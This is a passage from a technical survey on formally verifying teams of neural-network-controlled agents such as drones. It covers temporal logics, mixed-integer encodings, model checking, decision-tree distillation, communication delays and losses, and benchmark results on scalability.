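where cover₂ means that drone 2 is in drone 1's area. This formula sets no deadline, so a replacement that arrives a year later satisfies it. Writing ◇≤20 instead of ◇ sets a deadline of 20 steps. Without a deadline, no finite test flight can expose a violation, because the replacement might still be on its way.

*Strategic logics* can express which agents are able to bring about an outcome, which LTL cannot. In the best-known one, alternating-time temporal logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩p means that the group of agents A has a strategy that makes p true whatever the other agents do (*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, 2025). For example, ⟨⟨2, 3⟩⟩◇(cover₂ ∨ cover₃) means that drones 2 and 3 can eventually get at least one of them into drone 1's area, even if drone 1 obstructs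 them.

It also matters who chooses first. Suppose two drones meet head-on in a corridor, and each can move to the north or the south side. Drone 1 cannot enforce safety, because drone 2 might pick the same side. But drone 1 has a safe reply to each choice drone 2 makes, and a second operator expresses this weaker property.

A trained policy determines its agent's action in every situation, so the agent has no strategy to choose. Questions about strategy therefore arise when a network is used only for observation or advice, or when some agents have no fixed policy.

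### From a formula to a mixed-integer program

*Bounded model checking* searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps k. For a team of ReLU agents, one mixed-integer program can describe the whole run:

1. Create variables for the joint state at every step from 0 to k.
2. Connect each step to the next with the exact encoding of every agent's network and a piecewise-linear model of the physics.
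3. Add the negation of the requirement.
4. Ask a solver for a solution.

A solution is a run that violates the requirement. If no solution exists, the requirement holds for k steps from every allowed start. For the patrol, the negated requirement is that from some step onwards a drone stays away from base until its deadline has passed. Yes-or-no variables let the solver choose that step.

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to strategic logic. In their example, two aircraft use a collision-avoidance system that issues an advisory every second. Each aircraft uses nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 neurons. The pilot then has at most two accelerations to choose from.

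One question was whether the first pilot can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds. To refute this, the solver must find a bad outcome for each of the pilot's choices, so the program needs a separate next state for each choice. Over five seconds, this gives 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 later states instead of five.

The table shows running times in seconds, with a one-hour limit, when one program covers all cases. The columns give the intruder's starting height relative to the first aircraft.

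| Seconds ahead | 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | timed out | timed out | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | timed out | timed out | 9.63 | 9.22 |

The starting heights varied by only 2 feet in either direction, and the speeds were fixed. The aircraft also started 25 seconds before losing horizontal separation, and even the longest check ended 20 seconds before that point.

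The definition also lets the pilot choose differently in states that look the same from the cockpit. A positive answer therefore shows that a good choice exists in every situation, but not that the pilot can tell which choice it is.

### Agents with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* handles teams whose policies have memory by adding the policies' hidden states to the joint state and giving them their own variables in a mixed-integer program. The method first runs fast bound propagation. If that fails, it uses the bounds to settle as many undecided neurons as possible, then solves the program.

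The paper tests the method on a single simulated moon lander, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. Checks ten steps ahead took 396 to 553 seconds, about a quarter of the time the previous best method needed. Only some of the shortest checks, which bound propagation settled alone, were about ten times faster, although the paper describes the gain as about an order of magnitude.

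The team experiment has two or four agents that must spread out over as many landmarks. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight neurons and sees the positions of all agents and landmarks. The agents can start anywhere in a square 2 units wide. The two requirements concern only the first agent:

- it reaches a landmark and stays there (◇≤t□≤t);
- it keeps returning to a landmark (□≤t◇≤t).

t ranged from 0 to 9. Because the operators are nested, t = 9 involves states up to 18 steps ahead. With four agents, one program then contains up to 1,152 copies of a neuron. The running times, which the paper gives only in a chart, grew almost exponentially with t. The time limit was 10,000 seconds.

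The paper reports that the agent meets the requirement to stay at a landmark but fails the requirement to keep returning to one. These results cannot both be right for the formulas as printed, because an agent that stays long enough satisfies both. The two formulas are probably swapped, in which case the agent keeps returning but does not stay. Even then, success at the smallest values of t would be surprising, because the agent would have to get within 0.1 units of a landmark from any start in a step or two. These problems make the experiment better evidence of running time than of what the agents do.

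### Beyond a fixed number of steps

No algorithm can decide every LTL formula for such teams without a time limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* uses three partial methods:

- **Bounded search.** A violation within k steps refutes □p. If every run reaches p within k steps, that proves ◇p.
- **Lassos.** A *lasso* is a run that returns to an exact earlier state, including the agents' memory, and can therefore repeat forever. If p never holds along it, the lasso refutes ◇p.
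- **Invariants.** An *invariant* is a set that contains all starting states and that the system cannot leave. If p holds throughout the set, this proves □p.

Combining these ideas would also make it possible to check the patrol requirement. If the system never leaves a set of states (an invariant), and the drone reaches the base within k steps from every state in that set, then the drone keeps returning forever. If instead a run ends in a repeating loop (a lasso) that never passes through the base, then the drone eventually stops returning on that run.

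The lasso algorithm as printed can give a wrong answer because it looks for a state that can occur at two different times, without requiring the same run to visit it twice. Suppose a drone flies 1 metre per step towards a base 100 metres away and starts at either 0 or 1 metre. It is at 1 metre at step 0 in one run and at step 1 in the other, so the algorithm would wrongly report that the drone might never arrive. A program that uses the same variables for the whole run avoids this error.

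The method has so far been tested on teams only over bounded horizons. The experiments with unbounded horizons involve only single agents. One policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, and each check took less than 12 seconds. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, two of four checks timed out. These results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

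### Running the networks inside a finite model

If the world has finitely many states, a verifier can run the networks instead of encoding them. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) starts from the initial state, runs the network of the agent whose turn it is, and adds only the states its action can lead to. Repeating this gives a *Markov chain*, a model in which each state leads to others with known probabilities. A standard tool then calculates the probability that the team satisfies a requirement.

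In one test, three agents collected coins on a 4 × 4 grid. Their networks had two layers of 256 neurons, much larger than those in the mixed-integer programs. The chain had only 199 states, and the tool took 47 seconds to find a 36% probability of a collision. A simple betting game worked with more than 100 agents, while a model that included all possible actions reached its limit at 23 agents. But the chain for 100 agents in that game had just 100 states, so the number of agents is weak evidence of how the method would handle a large drone team.

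The method requires agents to take turns, and in the tests every agent could observe the full state. If a policy chooses its actions at random, the method replaces it with one that always takes the most likely action. For LTL formulas, a checker must also track progress through an automaton built from the formula. Marzari and colleagues warn that this can make the model exponentially larger.

### Replacing the networks with decision trees

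The other approach is *distillation*, which trains a simpler model to imitate the network and then verifies that model. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies it to five to seven simulated drones that search for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone moves one cell or stays and sends one of 128 messages to drones within range.

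They recorded 100,000 decisions by the networks and trained a *decision tree* for each drone, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. With five drones, the trees had about 1,800 questions each and matched the networks in 97.9% of new decisions. These trees used 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used only the raw observations matched the networks in 78.2% of decisions.

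The trees then became part of a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM. A joint model of all drones would be too large, so PRISM analysed two drones at a time, with the others replaced by random processes fitted to recorded runs. Adding up the collision probabilities of all pairs gives an upper limit on the team's collision probability. The analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

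Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 requirements on safety, progress and cooperation. For example, P≤0.01[◇collision] requires the probability of any collision during a 200-step run to be at most 1%. They report that five drones met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety, with a collision probability of 0.3%. The drones missed the other two because they captured all targets with a probability of 43.8%, below the required 50%, and divided up roles with a probability of 68.8%, below the required 75%.

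The count of 16 appears to be too high. Another requirement is to capture at least three targets with a probability of 70%. There are only three targets and both requirements cover 200 steps, so this is the same event that had a probability of 43.8%. At most 15 of the requirements, as defined, can therefore have held.

### Why a proof about the tree does not cover the network

A tree that matches the network in 97.9% of decisions differs from it in 2.1%, or about four times per drone in a 200-step run. One different move next to another drone can be enough to cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound:

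collision probability with the network ≤ collision probability with the tree + 200 × 0.021

The last term is 4.2, and no probability can exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. For the total to stay below 1%, the tree could differ from the network in only about one in 28,600 decisions, even if just one drone's errors counted.

The model also only approximates the trees. It adds random actions to represent their uncertainty and estimates the other drones' behaviour from samples. Farooq and Iqbal state that they do not claim conservative bounds, but they argue that sampling errors of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair would leave seven drones well below the 1% limit. However, errors of this size would add up to 1.68 points across the 21 pairs, raising the estimate from 0.41% to about 2.1%.

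They therefore also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six of the requirements.

| Outcome | Trees (%) | Networks (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3 | 0.2 | ±0.09 |
| Any boundary violation | 2.1 | 1.8 | ±0.26 |
| Minimum separation always kept | 97.2 | 97.8 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8 | 98.4 | ±0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8 | 48.2 | ±0.98 |
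| Coordinated capture | 82.4 | 86.1 | ±0.68 |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six requirements compared, though the safety results are close. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, which may explain why the collision rates are so similar. All six differences are larger than the 95% margin, so the trees behave measurably differently from the networks. The other 12 requirements, including two on safety, were not compared.

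This test is also stronger evidence about the networks than the proof about the trees is. It puts the networks' collision rate below about 0.3% without using the trees, but only for starting states drawn the same way as in the simulation.

A simple way to remove the mismatch between tree and network is to have the trees control the drones. Other work on distillation takes this approach for single agents. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) derives bounds on the difference between the real environment and a simplified finite model of it. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), the guarantees carry over to the real environment when the agent uses the distilled policy. The drones would perform slightly worse with the trees, which captured all targets less often than the networks. The estimates of the other drones'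 behaviour would still need a proven error bound.

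## What happens to the proof when sensing is noisy and messages arrive late or not at all?

Most proofs described so far assume that every policy receives its neighbours' exact, current states. Real drones measure with error and learn about each other by radio, so their policies' inputs may be slightly wrong, out of date or missing. A proof covers such a team only if the model includes these errors, delays and losses.

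### Four changes to the model

With sensor noise, the network receives the measured state x + v instead of the true state x, where v is an error of known maximum size. The network's input set then grows by that maximum in every direction, as in ReBAR's programs. Phillips and colleagues similarly start each drone's box from its estimated state plus or minus the GPS error.

The verifier must still track how the measured state depends on the true state. The two-neuron controller from the section on single controllers subtracts half of the measured value from the state. With a measurement error v of at most ν in magnitude, the next state is x − 0.5(x + v), or 0.5x − 0.5v, so the state settles within ν of zero. If the verifier treats the measurement as independent of x, a set of states with radius r around zero gets a radius of 1.5r + 0.5ν after one step, and the radius keeps growing at every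 step.

With a fixed delay of τ steps, the policy acts on x(t − τ). The model then stacks the current state and the last τ states into one longer vector, so n variables become n(τ + 1). The result is an ordinary neural feedback loop, to which the earlier methods apply. But the delay can change the answer. The two-neuron system now follows

next x = x(t) − 0.5x(t − τ)

The value of x still settles at zero with a delay of one or two steps, but with a delay of three it swings more and more widely. If x has been 1 for some time, its next swings reach −1.25, 1.5 and −1.78.

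When a message is lost, the receiver can hold the last value, use a default or switch to another mode, such as relying on its own sensors. This choice affects where the system ends up. Suppose the two-neuron system starts at x = 1, its first command moves it to 0.5, and the next four commands are lost. Then x ends at −1.5 if the motor repeats the first command, but stays at 0.5 if the motor does nothing. In a mixed-integer program, each message that may be lost adds a yes-or-no variable.

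Limited radio range makes the set of neighbours depend on the state. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026) defines agent i's neighbours as

Nᵢ(x) = all agents j ≠ i with |pᵢ − pⱼ| < d

where p is a position and d the range. If a verifier has a box for each drone, it can often tell that two drones are certainly in range or certainly out of range. Each remaining pair doubles the number of cases, so ten undecided pairs give up to 1,024. On a grid the test is exact. Farooq and Iqbal count two drones as neighbours if their squared distance is at most 64, which a model checker can evaluate with whole numbers. A changing neighbourhood can also make a barrier function jump, which is why GCBF+ has its smoothness requirements.

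### A neighbour whose last message is old

Suppose drones fly at up to 10 metres per second and send their states 10 times a second. If a neighbour's last message is 0.3 seconds old, the neighbour is within 3 metres of its reported position. If five more messages are lost, the last one received is 0.8 seconds old and the neighbour could be up to 8 metres away from that position, so the region that might contain it has about 19 times the volume.

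A verifier can simply inflate the policy's input set by this radius. The alternative is to carry the drones' past states in the joint state, so that the model knows exactly which old position each policy reads. For six drones with six variables each, the joint state grows as follows:

| Oldest message in use | Inflation radius | Variables with inflation | Variables with past states |
|---|---|---|---|
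| 0.3 s | 3 m | 36 | 144 |
| 0.8 s | 8 m | 36 | 324 |

If messages can be lost, the larger model also needs an integer to record the age of the message on each of the 30 links from one drone to another. The past states are exact copies, so they add no neurons and no approximation error of their own. They are far less of a problem for linear bounds than for a grid.

Inflation adds no state variables, but it loses the relation between successive messages. The proof therefore has to allow for a neighbour's reported position being 8 metres north of the true one at one step and 8 metres south of it at the next, a sequence no real drone could produce. If two drones are less than 8 metres apart, the reported position may be on the wrong side of the drone receiving it, and a policy that reads only this position may steer towards its neighbour.

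Predicting a neighbour's current position can give tighter bounds without using past states. If the message includes the neighbour's velocity and the neighbour can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s², its position after 0.8 seconds is within ½ · 5 · 0.8² = 1.6 metres of a straight-line prediction. The policy must then take the predicted position as input instead of the old one. In *Planning Not to Talk* (2022), each agent simulates its teammates while messages are missing, using the joint policy they agreed on beforehand and a model of the environment.

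Message delay depends heavily on message size. *NeuroMesh* (2026) measured radio links between three robots, 1 to 7 metres apart indoors. The best protocol had a latency of 4.8 milliseconds and lost 0.3% of packets. With large messages containing processed camera data, the latency rose to 2.7 seconds. A neighbour travelling at 10 metres per second moves about 5 centimetres during the shorter delay and 27 metres during the longer one.

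### Worst-case and random losses

The 8-metre radius is valid only if no more than five messages in a row are lost. A *weakly hard* constraint, which allows at most m losses in any k consecutive messages, can ensure this. The term comes from real-time computing, where such constraints limit missed deadlines. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) extends the constraint to include the strategy for handling a miss, because holding a command and dropping it lead to different systems.

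If at most five of any ten consecutive messages are lost, the neighbour is always within 8 metres. This constraint also means that after five straight losses, the next five messages must arrive. To use the constraint, the model has to track recent losses. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten messages, 638 are allowed.

Such a constraint supports a worst-case guarantee, which can hold for all time. *SAW* (2020) is a tool that verifies this kind of guarantee for nonlinear systems. The guarantee no longer holds once the communication network violates the constraint, for example because someone jams the radio.

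A random model instead gives each message a probability p of being lost, usually independently of the others. The proof can then establish only a probability of staying safe, normally over a limited horizon. The chance of losing h messages in a row at least once is at most pʰ times the number of places where the run could begin. With p = 10%, the chance of six straight losses on one link in a ten-minute flight is at most 0.6%. For the 30 links between six drones, the bound is 18%. In an unlimited flight, six straight losses are certain to happen eventually, so the 8-metre radius cannot guarantee safety for all time. Real losses also tend to cluster, because a wall that blocks one message usually blocks the next.

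### Designing a safe controller for a lossy channel

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) designs a controller together with a barrier certificate. The controller is remote, so its measurements arrive late, and both measurements and commands can be lost. The controller estimates the state from a model when a measurement is missing, and the actuator repeats the previous command if a new one is lost.

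The certificate here is low at the start and high in unsafe states, the reverse of the convention used earlier. Its expected value may rise by at most c per step. If it is at most η at the start and at least β in every unsafe state, then over T steps

probability of reaching an unsafe state ≤ (η + cT)/β

The test system is an electrical circuit with two state variables, or 30 once past states, estimates and commands are included. The reported values of η = 0.0228, β = 0.3131 and c = 0.000076 give a safety probability of at least 90% over 100 steps, or 5 seconds. The bound gets worse with every step and becomes useless after about 3,800. In simulation, the same controller violated the requirement when the delay rose from three steps to four.

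The proof of the 90% guarantee has a gap. The definition requires the certificate to be at least β only where the current state, the past states and the controller's estimates are all in the unsafe region. When the circuit first enters that region, its past states are still safe, so the certificate may be below β. If β was computed by the printed formula, correcting this would divide β by six and lower the guarantee to about 42%.

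*Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026) defines the unsafe set correctly and explains why the narrower definition misses violations. It also extends the method to polynomial dynamics. The controller sends a packet with commands for the next h steps. A buffer next to the actuator stores them and releases one per step until a new packet arrives. With n state variables and m command inputs, the extended state has n(τ + 1) + mh variables.

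| System | Variables, original | Variables, extended | Delay (steps) | Loss rate | Steps | Reported safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit (2025) | 2 | 30 | 3 | 7% of measurements, 10% of commands | 100 | 90% |
| Jet engine compressor | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4% of commands | 100 | 90% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 3 | 11 | 2 | 1.5% of commands | 200 | 93% |
| Academic example | 2 | 9 | 2 | 3% of commands | 200 | 93% |
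| Academic example, worse network | 2 | 12 | 3 | 7% of commands | 200 | 92% |

In 100,000 simulated runs of each of the three 2026 systems, at least 99% stayed safe, so the bounds are cautious. But the two guarantees reported for the academic example cannot be right for the sets given in the paper. The state (1, 1) is an allowed start and (3, 3) is unsafe. Tripling every variable multiplies a quadratic certificate by nine, so β can be at most nine times η, but the reported β is 15 times η. With a ratio of nine, the guarantees would be at most 88% and 87%.

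All of these systems are single plants with a single controller. The controllers are linear or polynomial formulas, not neural networks.

### Agents that disconnect on purpose

*Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a team stays safe for all time even though its agents are often disconnected from the network. Each agent estimates the state of the whole team. When disconnected, it uses only its own measurements, which contain bounded noise.

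The proof requires the team's combined estimation error to stay below a limit, scaled to 1. No agent can observe this error, but each can compute an upper bound on it from its own measurements and the worst network topology consistent with what it knows. A disconnected agent connects when its bound reaches 1. Connected agents disconnect together once all their bounds are at most 0.2. If any agent is disconnected, its bound is below 1, so the team's error is too. If all are connected, the error shrinks before it can cross the limit.

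In simulation, four agents each controlled the level of one water tank. All levels stayed within 2 metres of their target, and the network was disconnected for about 80% of the run. Each agent can be connected or not, so N agents have up to 2ᴺ topologies to consider, which is 16 for four agents and almost 17 million for 24.

The agents use linear feedback instead of neural networks. The proof also assumes that an agent can connect at the moment its bound reaches 1, so it covers the protocol's planned gaps in communication but not a radio failure when the agent needs to connect.

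### Neural policies on imperfect networks

Neural network verification has considered delay since at least 2019, when *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* included human delay in a collision-avoidance example. In *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, Montazeri and Siami (2025) prove that a neural feedback loop settles at its target under a constant delay of any length. They bound the network between two linear functions and test two matrices. On a system with three state variables, the test took less than a tenth of a millisecond. A method based on semidefinite programming, whose problem size grows with the delay, took 2.2 seconds in one configuration and failed in another.

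The fast test requires a *positive* system, in which variables that start at zero or above stay there, so a larger delayed state must never push a variable down. The two-neuron system violates this condition because it subtracts half of the delayed state, and it becomes unstable at three steps. Relative positions between drones can be positive or negative, so the method does not directly apply to collision avoidance.

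In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) consider a single lane where one car has a neural controller and the cars ahead or behind do not. They use a theorem prover to show that their model is collision-free for unlimited time, even if reaction time and braking force vary. They present this model as a basis for shields and for verifying the network.

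When every agent in a team has a neural policy, the evidence comes from experiments. *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026) notes that most learning-based work assumes reliable messages, and that delays noticeably degrade standard graph policies. One reason is that each layer needs another exchange of messages. If an exchange takes 0.1 seconds, information that passes through five layers can be half a second old. The paper's policy uses two layers and ran on board real robots.

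Other tests simulate the network's faults:

- In *MAST* (2025), each agent receives delayed messages from only some of its teammates.
- *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports strong learning with up to 60% of the links between pairs of agents missing.
- *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) removed 50%, 75% or 95% of communication. It reports that agents still reached their goals reliably and without collisions at 75%.

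The last of these used 50 episodes per condition. Even with no collisions in 50 episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate would be about 6%. By contrast, each of the proofs above leaves out either the neural policy or the team of learned agents.

### Promises that do not depend on fresh messages

Box contracts offer a way to combine all three. For the two-neuron agents in the section on contracts, the check let the neighbour's state lie anywhere in its promised set. If that state arrives by radio and the receiver keeps using the last value when messages are lost, the value may be old, but it is still in the promised set. The same check therefore proves both agents safe for all time, with any delay and any number of losses, provided that each agent reads its own state without delay and that the value it uses before the first message also lies in the neighbour's promised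 set.

A joint proof can be more fragile. The second pair in that section, with couplings of +0.6 and −0.6, was safe, although no box contract could prove it. The pair still settles if each agent reads the other's state one step late, but with a two-step delay, deviations grow by about 1% per step.

Fixed promised sets suit water tanks or a platoon better than drones whose paths cross. Drones can instead make promises that expire. In the swarm of Phillips and colleagues, each drone broadcasts a new box every half second, and each box is valid for 4 seconds, after which receivers discard it. A receiver could therefore miss six boxes in a row and still hold a valid one. This gives a guarantee only if the sender stays inside every box it has broadcast until that box expires, which their predicted boxes do not ensure.

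## How many agents, how large a network and how long a horizon have been verified?

For a single neural controller, several tools can prove a requirement over 50 control steps with a network of 500 neurons. No comparable figure exists for teams of agents. Some experiments with teams have many agents, some have large networks and some have long horizons, but none has all three. Several of the largest figures come from experiments that measured only running time and did not prove any safety property.

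### One learned agent at a time

The yearly ARCH competition gives the clearest record of what the tools can do. In the 2026 round, Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, which make up 23 instances because some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions. All the tools ran on the same type of server, with a 64-core processor.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | No result listed |
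|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

A falsified instance also counts as solved, because the tool has found a real violation. The results for immrax are not directly comparable with the others, because it treats the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Its result on a benchmark for controlling a rigid body's orientation is also unclear, since it appears as a violation in the results table but as a proof in the text.

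The next table gives times in seconds for selected instances. A dash means that no figure is listed.

| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Navigation, set-based training | 128 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
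| Navigation, standard training | 128 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Pole on a cart | – | 500 | 227, smaller start | unknown | – | – |

Network size explains little of the difference in times. The unicycle has the largest network that any tool verified, yet each of the three tools tried on it finished within 11 seconds. The quadrotor's network is less than half as large, but the quadrotor has 12 state variables, compared with the unicycle's four, and starts from a much wider range of states.

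How a controller is trained can affect the difficulty of verification more than its size does. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and the same task of passing an obstacle and reaching a goal, but one was trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA needed 181 times as long for the first as for the second. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and only 25 for the second.

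The cart benchmark has a long horizon of 500 steps, since its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA succeeded only after the starting range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40% of its original size, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too loose. They attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking to the required speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

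### Two years of progress

The competition has used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024, and the tools that took part throughout have settled only one more instance on its full starting set in that time. CORA could not verify the navigation controller trained in the standard way in 2024 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*), but it did so in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

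Running times changed more:

| Tool and benchmark | 2024 (s) | 2025 (s) | 2026 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, quadrotor | 215 | 30 | 33 |
| CROWN-Reach, quadrotor | 3,465 | 3,485 | 3,466 |
| JuliaReach, double pendulum | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| JuliaReach, cart with rotating weight | 184 | 232 | 66 |
| JuliaReach, navigation with set-based training | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.6 |

JuliaReach made the largest gains in 2026, after its developers rewrote the libraries for Taylor models, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Some of the gain therefore only recovered lost speed. On the double pendulum, the tool was 2.9 times faster than in 2025 but only 1.8 times faster than in 2024.

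In 2025, the tool NNV verified nine instances and falsified six, the same numbers as in 2024. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to its loose bounds. NNV does not appear in the 2026 results.

### The benchmarks closest to a team

None of the 12 benchmarks has two learned agents. Several come with two or three networks, but these are alternative controllers for the same machine, and each run uses only one.

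Adaptive cruise control involves two cars. The front car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and brakes with a fixed command of −2 m/s². The network controls only the rear car, which for 5 seconds must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second. All four tools proved that it does, but the proofs don't cover harder braking or a front car that reacts to the one behind.

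VerticalCAS has two aircraft, but only one uses neural networks. It has nine, as in the example of Akintunde and colleagues, while the other aircraft keeps to its course. The check covers ten one-second steps, from starting heights that vary by only 4 feet.

The requirement is also stricter than what the tools checked. The pilot can usually choose among three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences, and all of them must be safe. The tools instead used one of two fixed rules, choosing either the middle acceleration every time or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The second rule may not produce the worst run, because each acceleration also affects later advisories. The violations found this way are real, but the proofs cover only the assumed pilot behaviour.

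One tool in the 2024 round, GoTube 2.0, can handle any number of neural controllers in one system, according to its developers, but no benchmark tested it with several learned agents. It bounds the reachable states statistically. It verified the cart-pole system from the full starting set, which no other tool has done, but only with 90% confidence. It did not take part in 2025 or 2026.

### Larger networks outside the loop

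A separate competition, VNN-COMP, covers the verification of neural networks on their own, without the physical system or the feedback loop. Sasaki and colleagues note that some networks verified this way are larger than those in their benchmarks, which have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. But current methods still cannot verify networks as large as those used to segment medical images.

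Feedback runs a small network repeatedly, which makes it behave like a much deeper one. The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers and runs 50 times during the check, so a verifier that chains all the steps together must analyze 150 hidden layers and 9,600 neurons, plus the physics between steps. A result for a large network in isolation shows only that a verifier can handle one pass through it.

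The number of inputs is another limit. The competition's controllers take at most 12 inputs, but a drone controller that uses six of the drone's own variables and six from each of two neighbours needs 18.

### Results for teams

The table collects the main results for teams from the earlier sections. Neuron counts are per agent and cover hidden layers only. An asterisk marks analyses that gave running times or reachable sets but did not prove the team safe, and a dash marks a figure that does not apply or is not given here.

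| Work | Agents | Neurons | Steps | Dynamics | Time | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues* | 9 | 30 | 5 | linear | 21 s for 5 agents | reachable sets, no safety requirement |
| Dong and colleagues, one agent stationary | 2 | – | unlimited | linear | – | worst-case proof, if the agents stay in the domain |
| Dong and colleagues, both moving* | 2 | – | 1 | linear | 11 s | danger zone, pair not proved safe |
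| Dong and colleagues, larger team* | 10 | 40 | 1 | linear | 322 s per pair | running time only |
| *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops** | 50, one learned | 200 | 1.5 s of driving | nonlinear | 2.4 to 46 s | running time only |
| Akintunde and colleagues | 2 | 9 networks of 315 | 5 | piecewise linear | 10 s or timed out | worst-case check from tiny starting sets |
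| *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* | 4 | 16 | up to 18 | piecewise linear | limit of 10,000 s | worst-case check, doubtful verdicts |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | any number from 3 | 8 | 5 | finite | – | proof that a successful run exists |
| *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* | 50 | 64 per layer | unlimited | learned model with error bound | 47 s | disturbances do not grow, collisions not covered |
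| Zhou and colleagues* | 6 | – | unlimited | learned model | 7,207 s with training | certificate with too small an error margin |
| Brorholt and colleagues | 9 | any | unlimited | car-following model | 6.5 s | shield keeps any policy safe |
| Gross | 3 | 512 | unlimited | finite | 47 s | exact probability of a collision (36%) |
| Farooq and Iqbal* | 7 | decision trees | 200 | finite | 3 h 46 min | estimate for the trees, not the networks |
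| Marzari and Marchesini* | 2 | 32 | 1 decision | finite | – | statistical bound on wrong decisions |

The methods behind the entries with the most agents avoid analysing many different networks together. The 50-vehicle analysis involves only one network, the string-stability method verifies one representative vehicle, and the shielding methods don't analyse the policies. Simulations of GCBF+ had more than 1,000 agents, but they were test runs, so they do not belong in the table.

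"Unlimited" also has different meanings in the steps column. Gross's method covers every state that can occur in a small finite world, while the proof by Dong and colleagues covers continuous positions.

### Why the limits multiply

If a verifier follows several networks over several steps in one query, the query contains

agents × neurons per agent × steps

neurons. The programs of Gates and colleagues contain 30, those of Dong and colleagues for ten agents contain 80, and the largest in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* contain 1,152. Two drones with the competition's quadrotor network, followed together for 50 steps, would need 19,200.

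The difficulty depends on the size of the starting set as well as the total number of neuron copies. This is a fourth limit, which headline figures usually omit. On the unicycle benchmark, CLIPPER left 7 of 25,000 neuron copies undecided, but the car's starting position varies by only 0.05 units in each direction of the plane. A team that can start anywhere in a hall would leave far more neurons undecided.

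Drawing a new box after every step keeps each query small, but errors then build up, and more neighbours can make them grow faster. Suppose that each step reduces an agent's own overestimate to 90% and adds 10% of each neighbour's overestimate. If all agents start with the same overestimate, it develops as follows:

| Neighbours per agent | Factor after 5 steps | Factor after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
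| 0 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 117 |

With two neighbours, the bounds would probably be useless after 50 steps, even though a five-step experiment would look successful. Wider reachable sets also leave more neurons that could be either active or inactive, so a longer horizon makes a large network harder to analyse even when each query covers only one step.

Proofs by induction avoid this growth, but the single step they check must be safe from every state in the domain, not just from a small starting set.

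### Why the largest figures cannot be combined

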